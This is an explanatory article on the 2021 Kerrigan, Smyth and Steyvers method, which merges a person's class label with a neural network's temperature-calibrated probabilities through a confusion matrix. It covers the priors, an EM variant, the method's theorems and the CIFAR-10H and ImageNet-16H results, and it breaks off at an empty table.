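# Combining Human Labels with Model Probabilities: The 2021 Method of Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers

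## The problem of merging a person's answer with a model's probabilities

People and machine-learning models often classify the same things, such as X-rays, galaxies or photographs. Both make mistakes, but often different ones, so combining their answers may help. The difficulty is that the person names only one class, while the model gives a probability to every class. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, proposed a statistical method for combining the two. It produces a new set of probabilities, and the class with the highest one is the joint answer.

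Gavin Kerrigan, Padhraic Smyth and Mark Steyvers presented the work in December 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. All three were at the University of California, Irvine, where Kerrigan was a doctoral student in computer science, Smyth a professor of computer science and statistics, and Steyvers a professor of cognitive sciences. The paper came out of two grants that the US National Science Foundation awarded Smyth and Steyvers in 2019 to study how people and AI work together.

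### The task, and why the person gives only a label

The item to be classified, such as a photograph, is x, and its ground truth, the class that counts as correct, is y. There are K possible classes (10 or 16 in the paper's experiments). The person's answer, h(x), is a single label, while the model's answer, m(x), is a list of K probabilities that add up to one. Neither the person nor the model is always right, so the ground truth has to come from a more reliable source, such as expert labellers or information that the photograph doesn't contain.

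In one example from the paper, a person labeled a distorted photograph of a bear "dog". The network gave "bear" a probability of 0.86, which fell to 0.78 after a correction for overconfidence. Merging the two gave "bear" a probability of 0.74. The person's wrong answer changed the result only a little because the network's probability for "bear" was fairly high. If that probability had been lower, the merged answer could have been "dog".

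Nobody will write down sixteen probabilities for each photograph. A single confidence rating would be easier to collect, but Kerrigan and colleagues leave it out for two reasons: ratings take time, and people find it hard to judge their own confidence accurately. A good deal of psychological research supports the second reason. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe studies in which people answered questions like "How long is the Nile?" with a range that they were 90% sure of. The ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, caution that common ways of analysing such data mix up a real psychological bias with purely statistical effects. More recently, in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts rated their confidence on a five-point scale.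 They averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference too small to tell from chance over 384 ratings.

People's confidence ratings can still be useful. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, from the same group at Irvine, asked people to mark each answer as low, medium or high confidence. Using those ratings raised the accuracy of human-machine pairs from 92.8% to 93.3% on the least distorted images and from 73.8% to 74.8% on the most distorted. A method that accepts only a label from the person therefore discards some useful information, but it keeps the machine's confidence scores, which improved accuracy more. With the human ratings already in use, adding the machine's scores raised accuracy from 91.1% to 93.3% and from 70.1% to 74.8% on the same two sets.

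### The person's errors, class by class

A bare label says nothing about how far to trust it. The method gets that information from the person's record, in the form of a confusion matrix φ. Its entry φ(i|j) is the probability that the person answers i when the true class is j. Here is an invented one for three classes:

| Person answers | True class: bear | True class: dog | True class: cat |
|---|---|---|---|
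| bear | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Each column adds up to one. Out of 100 bears, this person recognises 65 and mistakes 30 for dogs. One interprets an answer by reading along its row. The answer "dog" is three times as likely when the animal is a dog (0.90) as when it is a bear (0.30), and ten times as likely as when it is a cat (0.09). So this person's answer "dog" is strong evidence against a cat and rather weak evidence against a bear.

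The matrix has one column for each class, so a bear in full sunlight and a bear in thick fog both get the bear column, even though the person almost certainly does better on the first. Information about how hard a particular photograph is must come from the model.

### The model's uncertainty, image by image

The model's probabilities do change from one image to the next, but they are useful as evidence only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be right if the model is calibrated. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) gives the example of an overconfident weather model that forecasts a 90% probability of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time.

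Calibration alone does not make a model good. With sixteen equally common classes, a model that gave every class a probability of 1/16 on every image would be calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, treat this as the weakest form of calibration. In the strongest form, the model's probabilities match the true probabilities for every input.

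Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model is off. One sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, by the confidence of the top class, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence averages 0.95 and it gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. In the other 40 its confidence averages 0.70 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The measure ignores how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other classes, which is a real gap for a method that uses the whole list.

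Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were badly overconfident, more so than older, less accurate ones. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that each of eight current models overstated its confidence, on average, when asked to state it on questions with images. The lowest ECE among them was 10.8%, for Claude Sonnet 5. These models reported confidence in their own answers, whereas an image classifier gives class probabilities, but anyone using the reported confidences in a method like this one would face the same problem.

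Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling as the remedy, and Kerrigan and colleagues adopted it. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Suppose a model gives bear 0.81, dog 0.16 and cat 0.03. With T = 2, the scaling takes the square roots, which are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.17, and divides them by their sum, 1.47, to give 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12. With T = 0.5, it squares the original probabilities before dividing, and bear rises to 0.96.

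Scaling never changes the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect the model's own accuracy. It can still change the joint answer, because the combination weighs the model's probabilities against the person's label. In the example, the raw model favours bear over dog by about five to one. The person in the table says "dog", which counts three to one the other way, so bear still wins. After scaling with T = 2, the model favours bear by only 2.25 to one, and dog wins.

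One chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the true classes of some labelled examples that the model did not train on. Doing this cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model gets all of these examples right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of everything. This can easily happen with few examples, since a classifier with 95% accuracy will get ten out of ten right about 60% of the time. Kerrigan and colleagues avoid a temperature of zero by adding a prior belief about T.

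### What the combination has to beat

The combination should be more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone, which is called complementarity. Beating only the person is much easier, because a weak labeller can do it by copying a strong model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the easier goal "augmentation" and the harder one "synergy". It describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that on average people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), only 30% of the cases reached complementarity.

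(Steyvers and colleagues use the word more strictly. For them a human-machine pair has to beat a pair of humans and a pair of machines as well.)

A vote between one person and one model can't be more accurate than the better of the two. Suppose the person's answer has a weight of 0.6 and the model's has 0.4. When they agree, the result is their shared answer, and when they disagree, it is the person's answer, so the vote is exactly as accurate as the person. Swapping the weights makes it exactly as accurate as the model. With equal weights and a coin toss for ties, its accuracy is the average of the two.

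To do better, the balance has to shift from case to case. It depends on the class the person names, through their confusion matrix, and on the model's probabilities for each image. The joint answer can even be a class that neither side put first. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes this possibility for human-AI teams in general. Suppose the person in the table says "dog", while the model gives cat 0.60, bear 0.38 and dog 0.02. The model's probability for dog is very low, and this person seldom mistakes a cat for a dog. The method therefore picks bear, which best explains both answers.

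This weighing assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true class is known, the person's answer gives no further information about the model's output. The two answers will still agree much of the time, since both depend on what is in the picture. If the person misses 35 of 100 bear photographs and the model misses 20, then under this assumption the model also misses 20% of the 35 that the person missed, so both miss about 7. If fog hides the same bears from both, the overlap might be 15. Two answers of "dog" would then be partly the same evidence, and a method that treats them as separate would count the shared part twice. Kerrigan and colleagues concede that the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

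### Combination, advice and deferral

Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three ways for people and AI to make decisions together. In the most popular, advice, the person sees the model's output before deciding, as when a radiologist consults a computer-vision system before reading a scan. In deferral, a rule sends each case to either the model or the person. Online moderation often works this way, with software removing obvious violations and people judging ambiguous posts. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers use the third, combination, which is less common. The person and the model both answer, and a formula merges their answers. Astronomers have used combination to find supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's.

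When a model gives advice, the person merges its answer with their own in their head. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe two ways this can fall short of complementarity. The two sources may have too little to add to each other, or the person may rely on the model in the wrong cases. Combining the two with a formula removes the second risk but not the first. Calibration also affects advice less reliably than one would expect. In one user study that Nalisnick and colleagues review, people did better when the model's confidence was deliberately skewed, and in another it made no difference whether the scores were calibrated. A formula, by contrast, calculates directly with the probabilities. However, the person no longer makes the final decision, and Steyvers and Kumar say that a statistical formula is no solution where a human has to make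 it. The person also has to answer before seeing the model's output, or the independence assumption doesn't hold.

The ideal rule for deferral is to hand a case to the person when their chance of being right is higher than the model's highest class probability. Deferral saves labour because the person sees only some of the cases, whereas combination needs a human label for every one. But deferral uses only one answer per case. If the model assigns a 78% probability to "bear" and the rule sends the photograph to the person, that probability has no effect on the final label.

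### Where the parts came from

None of the components of the 2021 method was new. Researchers had long merged classifiers' outputs with naive Bayes fusion, which Kerrigan and colleagues trace to Xu and others (1992). It fits a confusion matrix to each classifier and multiplies the evidence as if the classifiers were conditionally independent. Unlike a vote, it can in principle be more accurate than either of two sources, because the weight it gives an answer depends on the class. But it uses only the label from each source, so the same pair of labels always produces the same result, however confident the model was.

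Dawid and Skene's 1979 model also describes each labeller by a confusion matrix. They showed how to estimate the matrices without ground truth, by treating the true classes as unknowns and estimating them together with the error rates. Kerrigan and colleagues base one version of their method on this model, for cases where correct answers are expensive or missing.

Guo and colleagues brought temperature scaling to neural networks, though Mattei and Loureiro find the same one-parameter correction in a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test whether probability forecasts were calibrated. Kerrigan and colleagues kept the confusion matrix for the person, who gives only a label, but replaced it with calibrated probabilities for the model.

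## The combination rule and how it is learned from few labels

The goal is p(y | h, m), the probability of each class y given the person's label h and the model's list of probabilities m. Bayes' theorem rewrites it as

p(y | h, m) = p(h | y, m) × p(y | m) / p(h | m)

The denominator is the same for every class, so one can ignore it and rescale the results to add up to one at the end. The factor p(y | m) is the probability of the class given only the model's output. The factor p(h | y, m) is harder to estimate. It is, for example, the probability that the person says "dog" when the animal is a bear and the model has produced this particular list of probabilities. Measuring it would require a separate confusion matrix for every kind of list the model can produce.

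Assuming conditional independence removes this difficulty, because p(h | y, m) then equals p(h | y), which is an entry in the person's confusion matrix. The steps before this one hold for any person and any model without that assumption.

The factor p(y | m) is the true frequency of class y among images that get the output m, so Kerrigan and colleagues use the calibrated probabilities for it. Writing m_j for the model's probability of class j after temperature scaling, the rule is

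p(y = j | h = i, m) = φ(i|j) × m_j / Σ_k φ(i|k) × m_k

The rule multiplies each entry in the confusion matrix row for the person's answer by the model's calibrated probability for that class, then divides each product by their sum. It has no separate term for how common each class is, because the model's probabilities already reflect this.

### The rule at work

Suppose a person says "dog" but the model prefers "bear". The person recognises dogs well, with φ(dog|dog) = 0.90, and rarely mistakes a bear or a cat for a dog, with φ(dog|bear) = φ(dog|cat) = 0.05.

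| Class | φ(dog\|class) | Model, moderately sure | Product | Result | Model, very sure | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.0390 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.0485 | 0.72 |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.1080 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.0180 | 0.27 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

In the first case, the joint answer is "dog", with a probability of 0.71, even though the model gave "bear" 0.78. In the second, it is "bear", with a probability of 0.72. This person is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely to answer "dog" when the animal is a dog as when it is a bear, so the joint answer changes to "bear" once the model's odds of bear to dog exceed 18. Those odds are 6.5 in the first case and 48.5 in the second.

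In the paper's own bear photograph, where the person also said "dog", the calibrated probability of "bear" only fell from 0.78 to 0.74. This is a much smaller drop than in the first case above, which also starts from 0.78. The difference could come from the person's confusion matrix or from how the model divided the other 0.22. For example, the person could be the one above, who never calls a truck or a chair a dog. If the model gave dog only 0.015 and spread the remaining 0.205 over trucks, chairs and similar classes, the rule gives bear 0.74 and dog 0.26. The person's answer greatly raises the probability of dog, but it also rules out the trucks and chairs, which limits the fall in the probability of bear.

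### Why counting fails

The rule requires the person's confusion matrix and the model's temperature. Both are estimated from a set of examples that each have the person's label, the model's probabilities and the ground truth. The network has already finished training on other images and doesn't change.

φ(i|j) can be estimated by counting, but this takes many labelled examples. If the person called 3 out of 60 bears dogs, the estimate of φ(dog|bear) is 0.05. The matrix has K² such entries, which is 100 for ten classes and 256 for sixteen. With ten labelled examples spread at random over ten equally common classes, each class has a 35% chance of having no examples, so on average three or four of the ten columns can't be estimated by counting.

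Zeros cause a worse problem. If the person has not yet called a bear a dog, counting sets φ(dog|bear) to zero. Whenever this person then says "dog", the rule multiplies the model's probability for bear by zero, so the joint answer can't be "bear", even if the model gives it a probability of 99.9%. Collecting more labels fixes this only slowly, because a mistake that the person makes on one bear in 200 will be missing from a sample of 100 bears about 61% of the time.

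The matrix also describes one particular person, so a new labeller may need a new matrix. The temperature can stay the same, because it depends only on the model's probabilities and the ground truth.

### A prior for the confusion matrix

Kerrigan and colleagues therefore begin with a prior belief about each column and update it with the labels. The belief takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. It has one parameter, γ, for the right answer and another, β, for each wrong answer. The most probable value of an entry, given both the prior and the labels, is its MAP estimate (short for maximum a posteriori):

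φ(i|j) = (n_ij + a_ij) / (n_j + Σ_k a_kj)

Here n_j is the number of examples of class j, and n_ij is how many of them the person called i. The term a_ij is γ − 1 if i is the right answer and β − 1 if it isn't. It acts as a number of imaginary answers added to the real ones. As long as β is above 1, no entry is zero, so the person's answer alone can't rule out a class.

The paper sets γ and β so that, at the prior's mode (its most probable value), the person's accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy on its training images. That accuracy can be measured without asking anyone for a label, but it may well overestimate the person's accuracy, since networks usually do better on the images they were trained on than on new ones. The prior also treats the person as equally accurate on every class and equally likely to make each kind of mistake.

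A prior worth ten observations per class, with an accuracy of 95%, amounts to 9.5 imaginary right answers and 0.5 imaginary wrong ones. If the person then labels one bear correctly, the estimate for bears becomes 10.5/11 = 0.955. If they get it wrong, it becomes 9.5/11 = 0.864. Without the prior, the estimate would be 1 or 0, respectively.

With ten labels over ten classes, each column of the confusion matrix gets an average of one real answer, compared with ten imaginary ones from the prior, so the prior almost entirely determines the matrix. Each class is also estimated separately, so a mistake on a bear doesn't lower the estimate for dogs.

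If every kind of mistake is equally likely, the person's label raises the odds of the class they named against every other class by the same factor. The combined answer is then always either the person's label or the model's first choice. The rule can choose a class that neither put first only if the confusion matrix captures which classes this person tends to confuse, and ten labels are too few to reveal much about that.

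With ten labels, the accuracy that the prior assumes therefore matters most. If it assumes 95% accuracy with ten classes, each wrong answer has a probability of 0.05/9, so the combined prediction differs from the person's label only when the model gives another class more than 171 times the probability it gives that label. At 75%, the ratio has to exceed only 27.

In the code released by Kerrigan and colleagues, the script for the paper's calibration results sets the prior accuracy to 0.75 for every model, rather than to each model's training accuracy. This also changes the weight of the prior. With ten classes and the strength setting at 1, the prior is worth 0.9/(1 − accuracy) observations per class, which is 18 at an accuracy of 0.95 but only 3.6 at 0.75. At 0.75, a single observation moves the estimate to 0.80 if the answer is correct or 0.59 if it is wrong.

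### A prior for the temperature

The temperature is easier to learn because it is a single number estimated from all the labelled examples. It still needs a prior to rule out a temperature of zero.

Kerrigan and colleagues put a Gaussian prior (a bell curve) on the logarithm of the temperature T, so that halving and doubling the temperature are equally large steps. They set the mean to 0.5, a temperature of about 1.65, because they believed that deep networks tend to be overconfident. For the models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the standard deviation is 0.5, which puts 95% of the prior between temperatures of 0.62 and 4.4. For the models on the distorted photographs, a harder task on which they expected that calibration might be further off, it is 0.75, which puts 95% of the prior between 0.38 and 7.2.

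The MAP temperature is the one that maximises

Σ log m_y(T) + log p(T)

where m_y(T) is the scaled probability that the model gives to the true class of an example, the sum runs over the labelled examples, and p(T) is the prior. No formula gives the answer directly, so a program finds it by moving T in small steps in whichever direction improves the total.

In this expression, the sum grows with the number of examples and the prior doesn't, so the prior should matter less as the number of examples grows. But the released code for MAP temperature scaling adds the log prior to the average over the examples instead of the sum, which gives the prior as much weight with 5,000 labels as with ten. This may be part of why calibration hardly improved between ten and 5,000 labels in the paper's results.

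Kerrigan and colleagues also tried a fully Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible temperatures and confusion matrices, but kept the simpler version, which picks the most probable ones. The Bayesian version was sometimes more accurate but needed more labels. They report that it took about two minutes to fit to 5,000 examples on a desktop computer, while the other methods took seconds.

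### Learning without the correct answers

For cases without ground truth, the paper offers a version called P+L-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. (P+L, for probabilities plus labels, is the authors' name for the main method.) It needs only the person's labels and the model's probabilities, and it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the confusion matrix and the temperature.
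2. Apply the combination rule to every image. This gives each image a probability for every class, which stands in for the missing ground truth.
3. Re-estimate the confusion matrix by counting, but with fractions. If the person said "dog" and the rule gives dog 0.71, bear 0.26 and cat 0.03, the image counts as 0.71 of a dog called "dog", 0.26 of a bear called "dog" and 0.03 of a cat called "dog". Then add the imaginary answers from the prior, as before.
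4. Re-estimate the temperature. It should make the model's scaled probabilities fit the fractions from step 2 as well as possible, again with the prior.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new values, and stop when they no longer change much.

Dawid and Skene's original model would fit a confusion matrix to the classifier as well as to the person. With only one person and one classifier, that wouldn't work without strong priors, because many different pairs of matrices would fit the data equally well. For ten classes, their labels alone give a 10-by-10 table of how often each pair of answers occurs, which contains 99 independent numbers, but the two confusion matrices and the class frequencies have 189 unknowns. Replacing the classifier's matrix with a temperature cuts the unknowns to 91, and the classifier's full list of probabilities for each image provides much more information than a label.

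The procedure still has to treat agreement between the person and the model as evidence that both are right. If both mistake foggy bears for dogs, it will label the photographs as dogs and rate the person as good at recognising dogs. Examples with correct labels would reveal the mistake.

### Between two parameters and logistic regression

The paper compares simpler and more flexible versions of the method. The parameter counts below come from the paper and include every entry of a confusion matrix, although the last entry in each column can be calculated from the others.

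| Method | What it fits | Parameters | With 10 classes | With 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-parameter (SP) | one overall accuracy for the person, one temperature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| P+L and P+L-EM | a confusion matrix for the person, one temperature | K² + 1 | 101 | 257 |
| Logistic regression (LR) | free weights for both sources | K² + 2K | 120 | 288 |
| L+L | a confusion matrix for each source | 2K² | 200 | 512 |

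SP learns quickly because it uses all ten labels to estimate a single accuracy figure. But it cannot represent that someone confuses bears with dogs, however many labels it gets. The L+L baseline discards the model's probabilities and keeps only its top class.

Logistic regression is the more flexible relative of P+L. Taking logarithms of the combination rule shows the connection:

log p(y = j | h = i, m) = (1/T) × log m_j + log φ(i|j) − constant

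Here m_j is the model's raw probability, before scaling. The product is now a sum of one term for the model and one for the person. Multinomial logistic regression also scores each class with a weighted sum of the inputs, but it learns all the weights from data. Kerrigan and colleagues show that their rule is a special case of this regression. In that case, the model's log probability for a class has weight 1/T in that class's score and no weight in the others, the person's label has weight log φ(i|j), and the classes have no constant terms. The match is exact only if the regression takes the logarithms of the model's probabilities as inputs, rather than the probabilities themselves.

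Because its weights are free, the regression can correct errors that P+L can't. If the model consistently gives cats too little probability, the regression can add a constant to the score for cats. It can also make up for some of the double counting of shared evidence by giving both sources less weight. P+L fits the confusion matrix and the temperature separately, and doesn't adjust either one based on how well they work together.

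The regression needs more data. The full version, with a weight for every input in each class's score, has 2K² + K parameters for K classes, or 210 for ten classes, which is more than the number given in the paper's table. The regression needed several hundred labelled examples to outperform P+L on the distorted photographs, and it never outperformed P+L on CIFAR-10.

### How far estimation errors carry

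With few labels, both the matrix and the temperature will be somewhat wrong. The paper's Theorem 2 puts a limit on the damage. Let η be the gap between the true product p(h | y) × p(y | m) and the estimated one, for the true class of an image. If conditional independence holds, then on average

E[η] ≤ ‖φ − φ̂‖₁ + MCE

The first term is the sum of the absolute errors in all entries of the estimated matrix φ̂. The second is the marginal calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies for each class.

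The proof uses the fact that, for any numbers between 0 and 1, the difference between two products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ is at most |a₁ − a₂| + |b₁ − b₂|. Applying this to the two products separates the error in the matrix from the error in calibration, and averaging over images gives the bound. The estimation error therefore goes to zero if both terms do. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that with enough labels the first term will approach zero, but the second may not. A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration, however much data is available.

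The bound is of little use, though, as a guide to how many labels are enough. η is the difference between two numbers that lie between 0 and 1, so it can never exceed 1. But with ten classes, the first term of the bound already reaches 1 if each of the 100 entries is off by 0.01, which would be an excellent estimate.

The bound is loose because of a step near the end of the proof. Before that step, each entry's error is weighted by the probability of that combination of true class and answer. These weights add up to one, so the weighted sum in this example is 0.01. The proof then replaces every weight with 1, which makes the term a hundred times larger. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the term is typically much smaller than the bound, and note that one can divide the bound by K when the classes are equally common. That would still leave 0.1, ten times the actual value.

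Even with a tight bound on η, we wouldn't know how often the joint answer is right, because that answer depends on the ratios between products. In the second case of the worked example, the model gave bear 0.97 and "bear" won with φ(dog|bear) at 0.05. If the estimate had been 0.01, "bear" would have needed model odds of 90 to one instead of 18 to one, and "dog" would have won. An error of 0.04 in one small entry can therefore change the answer, and small entries are the hardest to estimate from a few labels.

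## How much accuracy the combination gained

Kerrigan and colleagues tested their method on two collections of photographs labelled by people. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues built the first, CIFAR-10H, to train networks on the full spread of human answers (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a thousand for each of ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which suited the purpose because people make very few mistakes on sharp photographs. Each of the 2,571 participants labelled 200 images, so every image has about 50 labels.

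The second collection, ImageNet-16H, comes from Steyvers and colleagues. It has 1,200 photographs in 16 classes, each at four levels of distortion. A photograph is a sum of waves of different widths, and the distortion shifts each wave by a random angle of up to 80, 95, 110 or 125 degrees, depending on the level. Larger angles make the object harder to recognise. The 145 participants gave 28,997 answers, at least six for every distorted image.

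The four networks on CIFAR-10H range from ResNet-110, which makes more than twice as many mistakes as people do, to DenseNet-BC, which makes fewer than people do. The two networks on ImageNet-16H, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, were retrained on distorted images. People are more accurate than both at the lowest distortion level and less accurate than both at the two highest.

No participant labelled more than a small part of CIFAR-10H, so Kerrigan and colleagues drew one label at random for each image. The "person" in the main results is therefore a composite of many people. The researchers used 70% of the data for fitting and 30% for testing, and averaged the results over random splits. On ImageNet-16H, the fitting and testing sets together hold over 7,200 entries per distortion level but only 1,200 photographs, so each photograph must appear about six times, each time with a different person's label,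 and can end up in both sets. This overlap probably inflates the measured accuracy very little, because a confusion matrix and a temperature can't store details of individual photographs.

The table gives error rates in percent after fitting on about 5,000 labelled examples. The last column compares P+L with the better of the human and the model.

| Images | Model | Person | Model alone | L+L | P+L | Errors cut by |
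|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-110 | 4.62 | 11.28 | 4.70 | 3.83 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-164 | 4.62 | 6.10 | 4.71 | 2.78 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10H | PreResNet-164 | 4.62 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 2.43 | 47% |
| CIFAR-10H | DenseNet-BC | 4.62 | 3.25 | 3.39 | 2.01 | 38% |
| ImageNet-16H, 80 | VGG-19 | 9.99 | 11.10 | 6.78 | 6.03 | 40% |
| ImageNet-16H, 95 | VGG-19 | 14.07 | 12.58 | 9.01 | 7.89 | 37% |
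| ImageNet-16H, 110 | VGG-19 | 22.99 | 15.51 | 14.07 | 11.62 | 25% |
| ImageNet-16H, 125 | VGG-19 | 39.76 | 22.07 | 21.89 | 19.63 | 11% |
| ImageNet-16H, 80 | GoogLeNet | 9.99 | 14.48 | 7.33 | 6.80 | 32% |
| ImageNet-16H, 95 | GoogLeNet | 14.07 | 17.22 | 9.93 | 9.67 | 31% |
| ImageNet-16H, 110 | GoogLeNet | 22.99 | 19.09 | 15.43 | 14.09 | 26% |
| ImageNet-16H, 125 | GoogLeNet | 39.76 | 27.06 | 25.64 | 22.60 | 16% |

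P+L is more accurate than either the person or the model alone in all twelve rows. Out of 3,000 CIFAR-10H test photographs, the person mislabels about 139, PreResNet-164 mislabels 150, and the combination mislabels 73.

The combination removes the largest share of errors when the person and the model are about equally accurate. PreResNet-164 and the person are less than half a percentage point apart, and combining them removes 47% of the errors. The reduction is only 17% for ResNet-110, which is much less accurate than the person, and 11% for VGG-19 at the highest distortion, which is much more accurate. The pattern has exceptions. The weaker of the pair makes 1.4 to 1.5 times as many mistakes as the stronger both for DenseNet-BC and for GoogLeNet at the highest distortion, yet the reduction is 38% for DenseNet-BC and 16% for GoogLeNet. Heavy distortion probably hides the same things from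 the person and the model.

The L+L column shows how much of the gain depends on the model's probabilities. On CIFAR-10H, combining two bare labels gives about the same error rate as the better partner, so nearly all of the gain depends on the probabilities. On the less distorted ImageNet-16H images, L+L achieves most of the gain. For VGG-19 at the lowest distortion, it removes 3.2 of the 4.0 points of error that P+L removes. At the highest distortion, it removes only 0.2 of 2.4.

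The probabilities also have to be calibrated to be useful. With VGG-19's raw probabilities at the lowest distortion, the joint error was 7.52%, worse than the 6.78% from discarding the probabilities. At the highest distortion, however, calibration made little difference (19.45% without and 19.63% with). Two more elaborate calibration methods did about as well as temperature scaling on CIFAR-10H and slightly worse on ImageNet-16H.

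### With ten labels instead of 5,000

Few people would label 5,000 examples just to set up a combination, so Kerrigan and colleagues plotted the error rate against the number of labelled examples, starting from ten. With very few labelled examples, P+L was already more accurate than either the human or the model alone, which is possible because the priors supply most of the information it needs. P+L-EM, which is fitted without correct answers, needed more human labels but also became more accurate than both.

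L+L never learned a useful combination on CIFAR-10H, and it needed many labels with VGG-19. The single-parameter version learned quickly but levelled off at a higher error rate than P+L, so a person's particular confusions matter once there are enough labels to estimate them. Logistic regression overtook P+L on ImageNet-16H after several hundred labels, so it must have learned something about the distorted images that P+L can't represent.

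Ten labels also improved calibration on CIFAR-10H. These are the expected calibration errors, in percent:

| Network | Alone: raw | Alone: 10 labels | Alone: 5,000 labels | With person: raw | With person: 10 labels | With person: 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.23 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 1.30 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-164 | 2.98 | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| PreResNet-164 | 3.03 | 2.31 | 2.27 | 1.87 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
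| DenseNet-BC | 2.18 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.27 |

("Raw" combinations use uncalibrated probabilities but a confusion matrix fitted on 5,000 labels.)

The combination is better calibrated than the network alone in every case. Increasing the number of labels from ten to 5,000 barely helps, and for ResNet-110 it makes the combination worse.

The low ECEs are due in large part to high accuracy, though. A predictor that always gave its answer a probability of 100% would have an ECE equal to its error rate. For the combination with DenseNet-BC, that error rate is 2.01%, compared with its actual ECE of 1.27%. Fitting a second temperature, this time to the joint probabilities, lowered the ECE of all four combinations to about 1% or less without changing any of the answers.

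### One person at a time

Because nobody who uses the method will have a composite person to work with, Kerrigan and colleagues also fitted a separate confusion matrix to each participant, using 25 of that participant's labels, and tested it on the rest. On CIFAR-10H, participants' error rate averaged 5.11%. Combining each person with ResNet-164 lowered the average to 2.87%, close to the composite's 2.78%. With the other three networks, the averages were 4.06%, 2.62% and 2.04%, also close to the composite's results.

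On the most distorted images, VGG-19 alone had an error rate of 21.92%, and the combinations averaged 20.87%. This is a relative reduction of 5%, compared with the composite's 11%.

This is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on mixing different people's labels. It is weaker evidence that learning someone's personal confusions helps, because 25 labels over ten classes is only two or three per class, so the estimates still depend mostly on the prior. The averages also don't show how often the combination did worse than the more accurate of the person and the network. Participants' error rates varied a lot, with a mean of 5.11% and a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so some participants must have been much less accurate than the network.

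### Where the gain comes from

The gain depends partly on the model's confidence, which determines how much the person's label counts. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by changing only the temperature of ResNet-164. At very low temperatures, the network is almost certain of every prediction, and the joint error rate approaches the network's own. At very high temperatures, the joint error rate approaches the person's, and near the calibrated temperature it is lower than both.

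The paper's Theorem 1 is an attempt to express this as a formula. The model's confidence ratio, r_m, is the probability it assigns to the true class divided by one minus that probability. The person's ratio, r_h, is calculated the same way from φ(h|y), the entry for their answer and the true class. According to the theorem, the joint answer is right at least as often as r_m exceeds 1/r_h.

The theorem is not always true as stated. It can fail for a person who has only bears and dogs to tell apart, calls 30% of bears dogs and recognises 90% of dogs. If this person says "dog" about a bear to which the model gives bear 0.71 and dog 0.29, then r_m is 0.71/0.29 = 2.45 and 1/r_h is 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, so the joint answer should be right. But the products are 0.213 for bear and 0.261 for dog, so the rule picks "dog". The proof assumes that no row of the confusion matrix can add up to more than one,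 but only the columns have to add up to one. If the model gave these probabilities for every photograph and was calibrated, the theorem would guarantee 97% accuracy and the rule would achieve 76%. The theorem does hold for a person who is equally accurate on every class and spreads their mistakes evenly, which is the kind of person the prior describes.

Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the partner also has to be right where the model is wrong. In a control experiment, Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the person with a second network and kept only that network's top answer. Here are the results, in percent, when the network supplying the probabilities was PreResNet-164, which made 5.33% errors alone:

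| Who supplies the label | Their own errors | Both wrong | Joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|
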